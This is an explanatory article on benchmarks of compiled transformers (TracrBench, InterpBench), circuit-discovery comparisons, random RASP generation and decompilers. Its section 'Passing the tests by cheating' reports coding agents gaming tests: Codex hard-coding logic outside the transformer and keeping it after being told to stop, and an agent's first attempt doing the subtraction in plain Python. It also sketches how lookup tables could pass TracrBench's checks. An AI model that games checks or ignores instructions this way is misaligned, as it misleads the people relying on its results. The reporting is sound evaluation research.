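The name of a TracrBench task is not an adequate answer key because it doesn't specify the algorithm. A model labelled "checks whether all elements are equal" might compare neighbours or count how often the first element occurs. The stored program shows which method the model uses, because Tracr built the weights from that program. The 1,000 tests only check that the construction worked.

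### Where the successes fell

TracrBench's tasks vary a lot in difficulty, so Thurnherr and Scheurer also calculated a score that gives more credit for harder ones. As a measure of difficulty they counted the RASP functions in a program, including uses of `tokens` and `indices`. Lines of code would be a worse measure: the prime test has several lines but uses only two RASP functions, `Map` and `tokens`. If $f_i$ is the number of functions in the program for task $i$, the score is

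$$\frac{\text{sum of } f_i \text{ over the solved tasks}}{\text{sum of } f_i \text{ over all tasks}}.$$

For example, a test might have four tasks whose programs use 3, 4, 5 and 28 functions, 40 in total. A model that solves only the three short ones would have a pass rate of 75% but a weighted score of 12/40, or 0.30, while a model that solves only the long one would have a pass rate of 25% but a weighted score of 28/40, or 0.70.

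| Model, with 20 examples | Pass rate | Difficulty-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 56% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 56% or lower | 0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 0.27 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46% | 0.23 |

The two columns would roughly match if the models had done equally well on short and long programs. GPT-4-turbo solved 57 tasks, which accounted for 29% of all the RASP functions, and failed 44, which accounted for 71%. The programs it failed to write were therefore about three times as long on average as the ones it got right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed about as many tasks as Claude 3 Opus but did better on the longer ones.

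The weighted scores depend heavily on a few tasks. Most programs use between 3 and 10 functions, most often about 6, but the longest uses 43 and so counts as much as seven typical ones. A single task could account for a difference as small as that between 0.29 and 0.31. Program length is also an imperfect measure of a task's difficulty, since another author might find a shorter solution.

GPT-4-turbo succeeded mostly on short programs, which is the more serious problem for anyone building a library. A library limited to the programs it could write would consist largely of small transformers, which are the easiest for a person to make and the least demanding test for a circuit-discovery method.

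### Is RASP rare, or does it require different thinking?

GPT-4-turbo solved 96% of the same tasks when it could write ordinary Python, so the tasks were easy and the difficulty came from RASP or the compiler. Thurnherr and Scheurer suggest that the models did badly because their training data contained little RASP. But they also write in the appendix that RASP calls for "a different mindset", and give sorting by counting as an example.

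If the obstacle is RASP's rarity, a better guide or some extra training on RASP code should remove it for newer models. But if the obstacle is finding parallel algorithms, newer models could still fail even if they knew the language perfectly.

The five checks could have helped to separate failures caused by unfamiliar syntax from those caused by an unsuitable algorithm. Unfamiliar syntax should mostly produce programs that don't run, which fail the first check. An unsuitable algorithm should produce programs that run but give wrong answers, which fail the second. Programs that solve the task in valid RASP but break Tracr's rules should fail one of the last three. But Thurnherr and Scheurer report only overall results, so we can't tell how many failures each cause produced. Their comparison with Python mixes all three causes, because the Python programs did not have to compile.

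GPT-4-turbo wrote many short programs correctly, so it had learned the basic syntax, which is ordinary Python with a handful of special functions. This suggests that the algorithms were the main difficulty. But long programs also offer more chances for mistakes of every kind. A model that used each function correctly 98% of the time would get 89% of programs with 6 functions right, but only 42% of those with 43 functions, even if it always chose a suitable algorithm.

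In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) investigated a similar question with esoteric languages, which people invent as puzzles or jokes. They wrote 80 ordinary programming problems and gave five language models the full documentation for each language. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, even with up to five rounds of feedback from running the code. Giving the models three solved examples raised their average score by only 0.8 percentage points.

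Sharma and Chopra attribute this mainly to rarity, and their error counts partly support this explanation. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, which have more public code or simpler syntax, GPT-5.4 mostly wrote programs that the interpreter accepted, and 35–60% of its failures were logic errors. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70–100% of attempts failed before the program started running. Sharma and Chopra also argue that hard problems alone do not bring models' scores near zero, since models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

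But esoteric languages are difficult by design as well as rare. Brainfuck's eight commands move along a tape of numbers and change them one step at a time, so even a simple sum takes many symbols. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that a proper test would require an artificial language of fixed complexity and models with different amounts of exposure to it.

A follow-up suggests that a language's rarity matters less when models can use tools. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) tested coding agents (language models that can edit files and run programs) on the same problems in four of the languages. The table compares the agents' results with Sharma and Chopra's counts of GitHub projects tagged with each language.

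| Language | Tagged projects | GPT-5.4, single answer | GPT-5.4, agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 98.8% | 15% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 100% | 80% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 70% |

All six agents in the study did worse in Brainfuck than in Whitespace, although Brainfuck is the most common of the four languages and has 16 times as many tagged projects as Whitespace. Rarity therefore does not determine difficulty. An agent that can run its code seems able to learn rare syntax quickly, but expressing the algorithm in the operations that the language provides remains hard.

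Examples helped in TracrBench but not in EsoLang-Bench, probably because Tracr's version of RASP borrows its syntax from Python. Sharma and Chopra make the same distinction when they discuss Michael Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, a language derived from Python.

The evidence suggests that RASP's rarity explains only part of GPT-4-turbo's failures, and probably the smaller part. A simple, direct test would be to describe the parallel algorithm in plain English and ask the model only to translate it into RASP. If the pass rate rose close to the 96% for Python, that would show that the hard part was finding the algorithm.

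### Newer models and coding agents

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of the TracrBench evaluation on newer models. All the scores come from models released between January and June 2024, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. The nearest substitute is the study by Sharma and colleagues, who also had models attempt simple tasks in an unfamiliar language and checked the results with tests.

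Their agents had a more favorable setup than the models in TracrBench. They worked through all 80 problems in one session, kept their files from one problem to the next and could run code without limit. They could make three submissions per problem, graded on six hidden tests. Across the four languages, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, and the weakest agent, Kimi K2.5, solved 11.3%.

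The strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code, a technique called metaprogramming. On one problem, Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand and failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck that passed them all. The generator could name memory cells and reuse routines, whereas a programmer writing raw Brainfuck has to track everything by position.

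Sharma and colleagues tested how much this mattered by forbidding it. In Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 then solved 27 problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. They also tried to teach the strategy to weaker agents, first with written advice alone, then with the advice and a small library of Python helper functions that contained no solutions to the problems.

| Agent | Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 | With written advice | With helper code |
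|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

This suggests a better way to get RASP programs than TracrBench's prompt, which relied on written rules and complete example programs. In Tracr, a RASP program is already Python code that assembles a program, so metaprogramming is easy. Someone could write tested helper functions for operations that are awkward in Tracr, such as breaking ties, selecting by two conditions or looking up an element that may be missing. An agent could then combine them, compile the result and check which inputs it fails on.

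With such tools, current agents could probably write most of TracrBench, given how easily GPT-5.4 handled stranger languages. The comparison is limited, though, because a generator can translate an ordinary Python algorithm into Brainfuck almost mechanically by using loops, and RASP cannot loop until a condition holds. For lists of at most ten elements, a generator could still write out every step of a textbook sort, but each step would make the transformer deeper. The resulting model would pass all five checks but be very different from the one that sorts by counting.

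### Passing the tests by cheating

Stronger agents may also satisfy the tests in ways that defeat the purpose, a problem the 2024 evaluation did not have to deal with. In *Can You Train a Computer?*, Papailiopoulos asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to build a transformer that works as a small computer. It had to execute programs in SUBLEQ, a language whose single instruction subtracts one memory cell from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is zero or less. Each pass through the transformer had to carry out one instruction and produce the input for the next pass.

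The agents could train the weights or set them by hand, but they were not allowed to program SUBLEQ's logic into the model's code. The tests required 99% accuracy and covered single steps, short programs, longer programs such as division and square roots, and random programs.

Both agents first tried ordinary training and failed. Codex then moved parts of the computation into Python code around the learned weights. This code fetched the relevant memory cells before the transformer processed them, rounded the results and determined when to jump. This version passed the tests. Claude Code set the weights by hand, which the rules allowed, but its first attempt replaced standard attention with a different function and did the subtraction in plain Python. When Papailiopoulos asked whether this was a real transformer, Claude Code answered that it was not. It then built a four-layer transformer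 from standard parts that passed the tests legitimately.

In a second round, Papailiopoulos suggested technical changes to Claude Code, including a switch to a vocabulary of 256 bytes. He also corrected it twice, once for modifying attention and once for moving the program counter, which records the current instruction, out of the transformer. Claude Code eventually trained a standard transformer with 4.9 million parameters that ran about 800 tests of unfamiliar programs with more than 99.5% accuracy. Codex kept using hard-coded logic even after being explicitly told to stop. Papailiopoulos warns against treating this as a comparison of the two agents, because he gave Codex mostly encouragement and it had attempted a version with much larger numbers. This was a single informal experiment, but it shows that a model can pass tests of its outputs while ordinary code does the computation intended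 for the transformer.

The addition contest's rules, according to Papailiopoulos, count an entry as legitimate if someone could put in different weights and use exactly the same code for another task. TracrBench meets that standard because Tracr writes the whole computation into the weights of a standard architecture, and the fifth check runs the resulting transformer. An agent that supplies only RASP code cannot hide a calculation outside the model.

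GPT-4 could still avoid writing an interesting algorithm, because Tracr turns any Python function of a categorical variable into a lookup table. The Python code for the prime test loops over possible divisors, but the compiled transformer only looks up the stored answer for each token.

An agent could extend this to a whole list by copying every element to one position, packing them into a single variable and calling an ordinary Python function to find the median or test for a palindrome. With ten possible tokens and ten positions, the table would need 10 billion entries, too many for Tracr to build in practice. With two possible tokens, it would need only 1,024, and the program could compile and pass every check. The stored program would describe the transformer accurately, but a circuit-discovery method would find little in the transformer except a large table. The five checks do not detect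 this, so anyone who uses agents to enlarge the library will have to read the programs or limit the size of the tables.

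## InterpBench and other uses of the generated programs

InterpBench is a library of 86 small transformers for testing circuit-discovery methods. Gupta and colleagues based almost all of them on RASP programs, 59 of which came from TracrBench. They trained a new network to follow each program instead of using the weights that Tracr compiled, because they considered those weights too unlike the weights of ordinary models.

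### Where the 86 models come from

| Source of the algorithm | Models | In the published comparison of methods |
|---|---|---|
| RASP programs that GPT-4 wrote for InterpBench | 16 | Yes |
| Later RASP programs that GPT-4 wrote for InterpBench | 10 | No |
| RASP programs from TracrBench | 59 | No |
| Indirect-object circuit, coded by hand | 1 | No |

For the last model, Gupta and colleagues simplified the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small. The circuit was not a RASP program, so they coded its steps by hand. They did this partly to show that their training method also works for algorithms that do not come from Tracr.

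*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) counts the released models differently, as 84 from RASP programs and two versions of the indirect-object model. The difference probably arises because the paper lists one program, which removes consecutive duplicates, among both the first 16 and the later 10.

Neither the paper nor the model repository explains why Gupta and colleagues used only 59 of TracrBench's 121 programs. The others probably did not train well enough. Iván Arcuschin's upload *Add new models* added ten models to the repository, along with their training settings. Training could stop early once a model reached 99.9% accuracy, and the random seed and the weight on one training objective varied between models, which suggests that the team reran failures with new settings. Nearly all the later models in the paper's list score at least 99.9% on all three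 of its accuracy measures.

Tan and colleagues applied the same procedure to 30 TracrBench programs to get additional models. Only 8 of the trained networks reproduced their program's behaviour on new inputs. Another 21 did not, and one program did not compile within the time limit. This low success rate would be expected if InterpBench already contained the programs that train easily.

### Why compiled weights look wrong

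Tracr gives every value of a categorical variable its own direction, so most weights and activations in a compiled transformer are zero and no two variables share a direction. Ordinary networks have few exact zeros, and many researchers think these networks store more variables than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. Compressing the residual stream, as Lindner and colleagues did, does not fully remove the difference, because components that the program never uses remain entirely zero.

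Gupta and colleagues argue that this could invalidate any evaluation on compiled models. In an extreme case, a rule that keeps every component with nonzero weights would immediately find most of a compiled transformer's circuit, but in GPT-2 it would include every component in every circuit.

They measured the difference on the program from the Tracr section that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". They compared a compiled transformer, a retrained one and one that had learned the task in the ordinary way, using histograms of the weights in one feed-forward matrix. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of weights that fall in bar $i$ of two histograms, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

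$$\sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is 0 when the histograms are identical. The divergence from the ordinary model was 6.87 for the compiled transformer and 0.16 for the retrained one.

This is a weak test of realism because it covers only one task and a histogram ignores where the weights are. Shuffling a trained network's weights would destroy its algorithm without changing the score. Gupta and colleagues also tested how the models respond to circuit discovery. They ran one method at many thresholds, mean-ablated the components it rejected and recorded the remaining accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with ordinary models' accuracy across thresholds was 0.80 for the retrained models and 0.57 for the compiled models.

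### Retraining, and what it does to the answer key

The new network has up to four attention heads per layer, more than the program needs, so that some components can lie outside the circuit. During training, Gupta and colleagues run the compiled transformer on one input but replace one component's activations with those from another input. They make the same swap in the matching component of the new network and train the new network to give the same output as the compiled one. They also swap activations in components outside the circuit and penalise the network if its output changes. A third objective rewards correct answers when nothing has been swapped.

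InterpBench extends an older method by adding the penalty on components outside the intended circuit. Networks trained without this penalty learned to give the right answers but did part of the computation outside the circuit. In each of the 16 main models, which were trained with the penalty, swapping any single outside component changed at most 9% of the outputs, and usually none.

The results are worse when all the components outside the circuit are ablated at once. Under mean ablation, the 14 models that choose between categories kept between 63% and 100% accuracy. The running-fraction model got no answers within 0.05 of the correct fraction, and only 84% within 0.25. Gupta and colleagues note that ablating many components together can push any network into states that never occurred in training. After a similar test that set single components to zero, they also acknowledge that the circuits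 may not be entirely true.

Part of the trouble may come from swapping only one outside component at a time. Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, suspected that this lets outside components back each other up, so that when training disables one, another still supplies the information. They therefore swapped each outside component with 50% probability, so training often disabled several at once. Gupta and colleagues adopted this change for the 69 models they added later. The TracrBench models may therefore have more reliable circuits than the 16 models in the published comparison.

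### Comparing circuit-discovery methods

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the 16 main models. None of these models comes from a TracrBench program.

- ACDC works backwards from the output, removing one connection at a time and keeping those whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold.
- Subnetwork probing trains a mask that removes as much of the network as possible while preserving its behaviour. One version masks components and the other masks connections.
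- Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once.
- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages gradients from several points between two inputs, which makes the estimate more accurate.

Each method can return a larger or smaller circuit depending on its settings, so the comparison used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which summarizes performance across the whole range of sizes. If a method gives every connection a score, the AUROC is the probability that a random connection from the true circuit scores higher than a random one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

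| ACDC compared with | p-value | Chance that a random ACDC result is the better one |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 91% |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.0004 | 74% |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.028 | 54% |
| EAP-IG | 0.10 | 56% |

ACDC clearly beat EAP and the component version of subnetwork probing. In an earlier evaluation on a few tasks, mostly with circuits that people had found by hand, ACDC and subnetwork probing performed about equally well. The clear difference between the two here is the best evidence that a library of known circuits is useful.

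The other two results are less clear. A 54% chance of doing better is almost no advantage. Gupta and colleagues report using the Mann–Whitney test, but with 16 results per method and an advantage this small, that test would give a p-value of about 0.7. The published values fit a paired test, which compares two methods model by model and can detect small but consistent differences. Even so, a standard correction for the ten pairwise comparisons would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, and the p-value of 0.028 is above that. Gupta and colleagues also conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC because the difference was not significant, but 16 models are too few to show that two methods are equal.

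The choice of models is another weakness. Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the tasks and reported that some did not work as intended and that others were "pure memorization". They considered five of the public models the most robust, including the running-fraction model and one that removes consecutive duplicates. The 16 also include a model that classifies each token as positive, negative or neutral based on its emojis, which a network can do with a lookup table.

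Tan and colleagues reran all five methods in 2026 on a different set of 16 models, 15 from InterpBench and one they trained from a TracrBench program. The table shows each method's median AUROC over all thresholds, along with its precision and recall when it could return no more connections than the true circuit contains. Precision is the share of returned connections that are correct, and recall is the share of the true circuit that the method found.

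| Method | Median AUROC | Median precision | Median recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.848 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

ACDC and EAP-IG again performed best, but EAP, which did worst in the first comparison, was now close behind them. This comparison used different models, and Tan and colleagues first used a separate set of models to choose how to turn each method's scores into circuits, so it is hard to tell why the results changed. The ranking also depends on how the AUROC is calculated. When they used ten fixed circuit sizes instead of every threshold, EAP-IG had the highest median.

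The last two columns show that a method can have an AUROC near 1 and still make many mistakes, because true circuits are small. If 15 of a model's 262 possible connections belong to the circuit, an AUROC of 0.95 means that an average of 12 wrong connections rank above each correct one. None of the five methods had a median recall above 0.6, even on these tiny models.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses 16 InterpBench models to test CircuitLasso, a method that needs less computation, by counting missing and extra connections. Its error count matched EAP-IG's on 11 models and differed by at most one on the other five. Missing connections made up 81% of CircuitLasso's errors, 75% of EAP-IG's and 72% of EAP's.

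### What passing or failing shows

InterpBench's models are far simpler than language models. Each performs one task, and many are very small. The one that doubles each number, for example, has 384 weights in its attention and feed-forward layers. Gupta and colleagues defend the benchmark as a "worst-case analysis", meaning that a method that cannot find the right circuit in these models will not find it in a large language model either. In this sense, the models are the easiest case for the method. Thurnherr and Scheurer likewise argue that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones.

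Failure on InterpBench is strong evidence against a method only if the test models are easier than language models in every respect that matters to the method, and retrained models may not be. Gupta and colleagues found that the retrained models had very small gradients, possibly because the team had trained them until they made no errors on the validation data. EAP and subnetwork probing rely on gradients, so they may have scored badly because of the training procedure, and might still work on a language model.

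A pass proves less than a failure. It shows that a method can recover a known circuit from a small network that performs one task, and it rules out errors serious enough to appear in a network that simple. It does not show that the method can handle redundancy like that of GPT-2's backup heads, because InterpBench's training is designed to prevent such redundancy.

Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend TracrBench for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them, because they consider 121 models too few and the compiled weights too unlike trained ones. Someone who kept adjusting a method until it did well on compiled transformers could end up with something close to the rule of looking for nonzero weights. Retraining removes the zeros, but a method can still overfit to a small library.

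### Several tasks in one model

Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to make the models more realistic by training one network to do several tasks. An extra token at the start of the input specifies the task, and one attention head reads it. The tasks use separate attention heads but share feed-forward layers. They aimed to produce neurons that each respond to unrelated things, as many neurons in language models appear to do.

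They designed circuits by hand for four tasks instead of using the generated programs. Two of the tasks, removing consecutive duplicates and extracting the unique tokens, came from InterpBench, and the other two were about brackets. Random strings of brackets are almost never balanced, so a network could reach about 99% accuracy by always answering "no", much as the faulty palindrome program could pass TracrBench's random tests. They solved this by mixing balanced strings with strings that fail in different ways.

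Swapping activations between tasks caused another problem, because one task's input could contain a token missing from the other's vocabulary. The researchers replaced such tokens with random ones from the right vocabulary. They ran out of time before checking whether the shared layers contained neurons with several unrelated roles.

### Checking a measure before using it on language models

Sun and Toneva also used the training method without the programs, producing the 600 transformers for their own permutation task. They used these to check their similarity score on models known to share an algorithm before applying it to models whose algorithms were less certain.

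They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits, and that the circuit is consistent within each family. The scores matched these findings, averaging 0.13 between the families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. A method validated on models with known algorithms still needs to be checked in this way on ordinary models.

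### Explaining components as well as finding them

Circuit discovery identifies only which components matter, but the RASP programs also specify what each component does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues used these specifications to test language models as interpretability researchers in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). They traced 163 components in InterpBench's 84 RASP models to the program variables they implement, then gave each component a short description and one of five labels. In the running-fraction model, for example, a feed-forward layer that detects "x" is labeled an "indicator", and the head that averages the result is labeled an "aggregator". They left out the indirect-object models because an agent might remember the published analyses.

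The agent received the circuit and some example inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. It examined each component, proposed a role for it and wrote code to test the proposal. Two language models graded its descriptions, and the lower grade counted.

| Model behind the agent | Correct labels | Description score (0 to 1) | Tasks identified | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
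| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The label scores overstate the agents' ability, because 72 of the 163 components are labelled "mapper" and an agent that always gave this answer would be right 44% of the time. The description scores are considerably lower. Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models usually proposed roles that fitted their observations, but designed incomplete tests or wrote code that failed.

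The circuits are also short, averaging 1.94 components. As a harder test, Khan and colleagues gave the agent a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers, which other researchers had found in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent explained eight components correctly. With GPT-5.4, it got six right and three partly right. Khan and colleagues again judged the explanations against a published human analysis, which has the weaknesses that the library was meant to avoid.

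### Learning from the library

Tan and colleagues used the models as training data. They trained a single network on many known circuits to predict which connections belong to the circuit of a new model, whereas most discovery methods start from scratch on every model. The network reached a median AUROC of 0.946 on the 16 test models, using the ten fixed circuit sizes. When it could return no more connections than the true circuit contains, its median recall was 0.46, lower than that of ACDC or either version of EAP.

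This is closer to developing a method than to testing one, so the predictor may have learned features that only InterpBench-style models share. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to such models. They grouped models whose programs or circuits matched under any of five checks, and kept each group entirely in either the training set or the test set, to avoid testing on near-copies of the training models.

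The checks showed that InterpBench is repetitive. Of the 84 RASP models, one was defective and 48 had the same circuit as one of 8 others, which left 35. After adding their 8 TracrBench models and removing two more that were too similar to test models, Tan and colleagues had 25 models to train on. These fell into only 7 groups, which is far less variety than methods that learn from known circuits need.

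## Programs produced by random generation and by search

Tan and colleagues had only 25 known circuits to learn from, but neural networks usually need thousands of examples. A computer can generate that many RASP programs without a language model by combining the basic operations at random. It can also search for a program that fits a set of examples. Searching produces far fewer programs but makes it possible to prove them correct.

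### Assembling programs at random

Researchers built the largest collections to train decompilers, which are neural networks that recover a program from a transformer's weights. Training one requires many pairs of programs and weights, and Tracr can produce the weights for any program it accepts. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 pairs for *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, and Baker (2023) generated between 800,000 and 900,000 for *Inverse Tracr*, a Cambridge master's thesis. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Langosco and co-authors also trained networks to recover code from models compiled with Tracr.

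Thurnherr and Riesen's generator builds a program line by line from a pool of variables:

1. The pool starts with `tokens` and `indices`.
2. The generator picks one of five RASP operations at random, favouring those that are common in handwritten programs.
3. It fills the operation's inputs with random variables of the right type from the pool. If the operation also needs a function or a comparison, the generator picks one from a fixed list.
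4. It adds the result to the pool and repeats.
5. After a set number of lines, it starts removing variables from the pool as it uses them. Operations often take several inputs but produce only one output, so the pool eventually shrinks to a single variable, which becomes the program's output.

Thurnherr and Riesen then discarded programs that crashed the compiler, failed Tracr's validator or had more than 15 lines. They also discarded programs with more than two SequenceMap operations, because these could take minutes to compile. The remaining programs have 5 to 12 lines.

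Baker's generator samples a fixed number of operations, then returns the variable at the end of the longest chain and deletes every line that does not feed into it. Sampling a program takes about 10 milliseconds. Compiling one with 30 operations takes about 200 milliseconds on average, but some compilations never finish, so Baker stopped any that took longer than 60% of the previous ones. A 12-thread machine produced 55 pairs per second, so 800,000 pairs take about four hours.

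### Many programs, few meanings

Random generation can produce many programs because the choices for each line multiply. If each line could be written in 20 ways, there would be more than 25 billion eight-line programs. But few of them do anything a person would recognise as a task. Baker gives the following example, rewritten in the notation of the earlier sections. `c` and `d` stand for constants that the printed version omits.

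```
shift  = indices - c
zero   = tokens - tokens
square = shift * shift
fixed  = zero or d
all    = select(indices, zero, true)
mean   = aggregate(all, indices)
near   = select(square, mean, <)
result = aggregate(near, fixed)
```

The second line subtracts every token from itself, which gives 0 at every position. The fourth line turns each 0 into the constant `d`, because Python evaluates `0 or d` as `d`. The last line therefore averages copies of `d`, which gives `d` wherever `near` selects something and the default value elsewhere. The output depends on the positions and the input's length but not on the tokens, so [3, 1, 2] and [2, 2, 2] give the same result.

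The sixth line also averages several different indices, which breaks one of Tracr's rules, so a compiled version might not match the code. Baker describes filters for program length, compilation time and memory, but none for this fault.

Baker acknowledges that the generator often produces programs that give the same output for every input. Thurnherr and Riesen examined 10,000 of their programs and found that about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs. Only about 5% had identical code.

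Programs with constant outputs also make bad tests for circuit discovery. In a transformer that runs the program above, every component's activations depend only on the input's length. Replacing them with activations from another input of the same length changes nothing, so a method that uses resample ablation would correctly find that no component matters. But the answer key would list a component for each operation in the program, so the empty circuit would count as a failure. Discarding programs whose outputs never vary would remove the worst cases. Baker suggests preventing them by tracking, as the generator builds a program, which values each variable can take.

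### Training decompilers

Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler receives each weight matrix as one token and writes the program piece by piece. They tested it on 1,000 new programs in two ways. In one test, they gave it the correct beginning of the program before each prediction. In the other, it continued from its own earlier output, as it would in real use.

| Share of 1,000 decompiled programs | Given the correct beginning | Continuing from its own output |
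|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original | 30% | 26% |
| Compile without errors | 60% | 91% |
| Equivalent to the original | 41% | 73% |

The paper's abstract reports more than 30% exact matches and more than 70% equivalent programs, but these figures come from different tests. The figures relevant to real use are 26% and 73%.

The decompiler probably produced more working programs when it continued from its own output because the same program can be written in several ways. For example, it might define two independent variables in the opposite order from the original. If it then has to continue from the original's lines, its next line may not fit. Equivalent programs can also use different functions. In an example from Thurnherr and Riesen, the original and decompiled programs apply different functions to a count. One takes the absolute value, and the other replaces negative numbers with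 0. The results are the same because a count is never negative.

The 73% may overstate what the decompiler learned. A program with a constant output is easy to match, since any other program that always gives that output is equivalent. Thurnherr and Riesen also don't report removing test programs that appeared in the training data, and with so many repeated functions there was probably some overlap.

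Baker's decompiler had 774 million parameters and predicted 73% of tokens correctly, but only 0.4% of whole programs. Its programs could be longer than Thurnherr and Riesen's. It wrote all the lines at once, without seeing its earlier output. If it left out a line, all the later lines moved up and counted as wrong. It had the most trouble with element-wise operations, especially when Tracr had merged several into one feed-forward layer.

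Tracr compiles programs by fixed rules, and Baker points out that ordinary code could reverse them, so decompiling its models doesn't require a neural network. A learned decompiler would be useful if it also worked on trained weights, so Baker tried two kinds of model that fall between compiled and trained ones. The first kept Tracr's weights but compressed the residual stream. The second had all its weights trained from scratch to reproduce the output of each layer in a compiled model.

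| Models to decompile | Number of distinct models | Correct tokens | Correct whole programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled by Tracr | 800,000–900,000 | 73% | 0.4% |
| Compressed | 150,000 | 66% | 0.3% |
| Trained by imitation | 71,000 | 60% | 0% |

Accuracy fell as the weights became more realistic, but the amount of training data fell as well, so the table does not show which mattered more. Even 60% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because every line has the same number of slots, and the slots an operation doesn't use contain a filler token that is easy to predict.

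The 71,000 imitation-trained models could be useful as a library in their own right, since InterpBench has only 86, but their quality is less certain. Baker accepted a compressed model only if it had at least 90% agreement with the original's outputs and a small error in its layers' outputs. The imitation-trained models used the same training setup, and their programs came from the same random generator.

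Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler was also about 1,000 times larger than the models it could decompile, which would make the approach impractical for large language models. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) do without such a decompiler by rewriting a trained transformer directly as a program and then simplifying that program.

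### Searching for a program that fits examples

Search starts with a task and looks for a program that performs it. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, use C-RASP, whose programs accept or reject strings. Each rule computes a count or a true/false value at every position, and the symbol # counts the positions so far where a condition holds. This program, adapted from theirs, recognises balanced brackets:

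```
opens  = #[
closes = #]
bad    = opens < closes
accept = (#bad = 0) and (opens = closes)
```

The table shows how it processes a string of four brackets.

| | [ | ] | ] | [ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `opens` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| `closes` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| `bad` | F | F | T | F |
| `#bad` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `accept` | F | T | F | F |

Only the last value of `accept` counts. The string has two brackets of each kind, but the program rejects it because the third is a closing bracket with no earlier opening bracket to match.

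To find such programs, Jiang and colleagues use simulated annealing, a method that makes small random changes and mostly keeps those that help. They first fix the number of rules of each type and the largest constant. At each step, the search changes one rule, for example by replacing "and" with "or" or by rewriting the whole expression. It then calculates a score, where lower is better:

$$E = 1000 \times \text{wrong examples} + 200 \times \text{unused rules} + 100 \times \text{program size}.$$

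The search always accepts a change that lowers the score or leaves it the same. If a change raises the score by $\Delta$, the search accepts it with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$. The temperature $T$ starts at 1 and falls over time, apart from small periodic increases. Accepting some changes that raise the score is supposed to help the search escape from dead ends. But with the published settings, the smallest possible increase in score is 100, so the probability is at most $e^{-100}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. Unless the software rescales the scores, the search in practice never accepts a change that raises the score.

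Jiang and colleagues tested the search on 18 languages (sets of strings) that C-RASP can express. For each one, they used 800 examples for the search and held back about 200 for evaluation, with strings of up to 100 characters. For 13 of the languages, the search took 1.6 to 90 seconds to find a program that classified every example correctly. Its failures included one of the easiest tasks, recognising strings that contain at least one "a", where it reached only 93% accuracy. It also failed, as expected, on four languages that C-RASP cannot express, with 76% to 83% accuracy on the search examples.

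For brackets nested at most two deep, the search returned a program that classified all the held-out examples correctly but got 2 of the 800 search examples wrong. Testing on the held-out examples alone would not have shown that the program was incorrect.

### Proving that two programs agree

Jiang and colleagues can also check whether two C-RASP programs accept exactly the same strings. They translate both into Lustre, a language for embedded control software in which every variable is a stream of values. A count such as `#bad` becomes a running total that increases by 1 whenever `bad` is true. Both programs receive the same input, and a model checker called Kind 2 tries to prove that they always give the same answer at the end of a string. If they don't, Kind 2 can return a string on which they differ.

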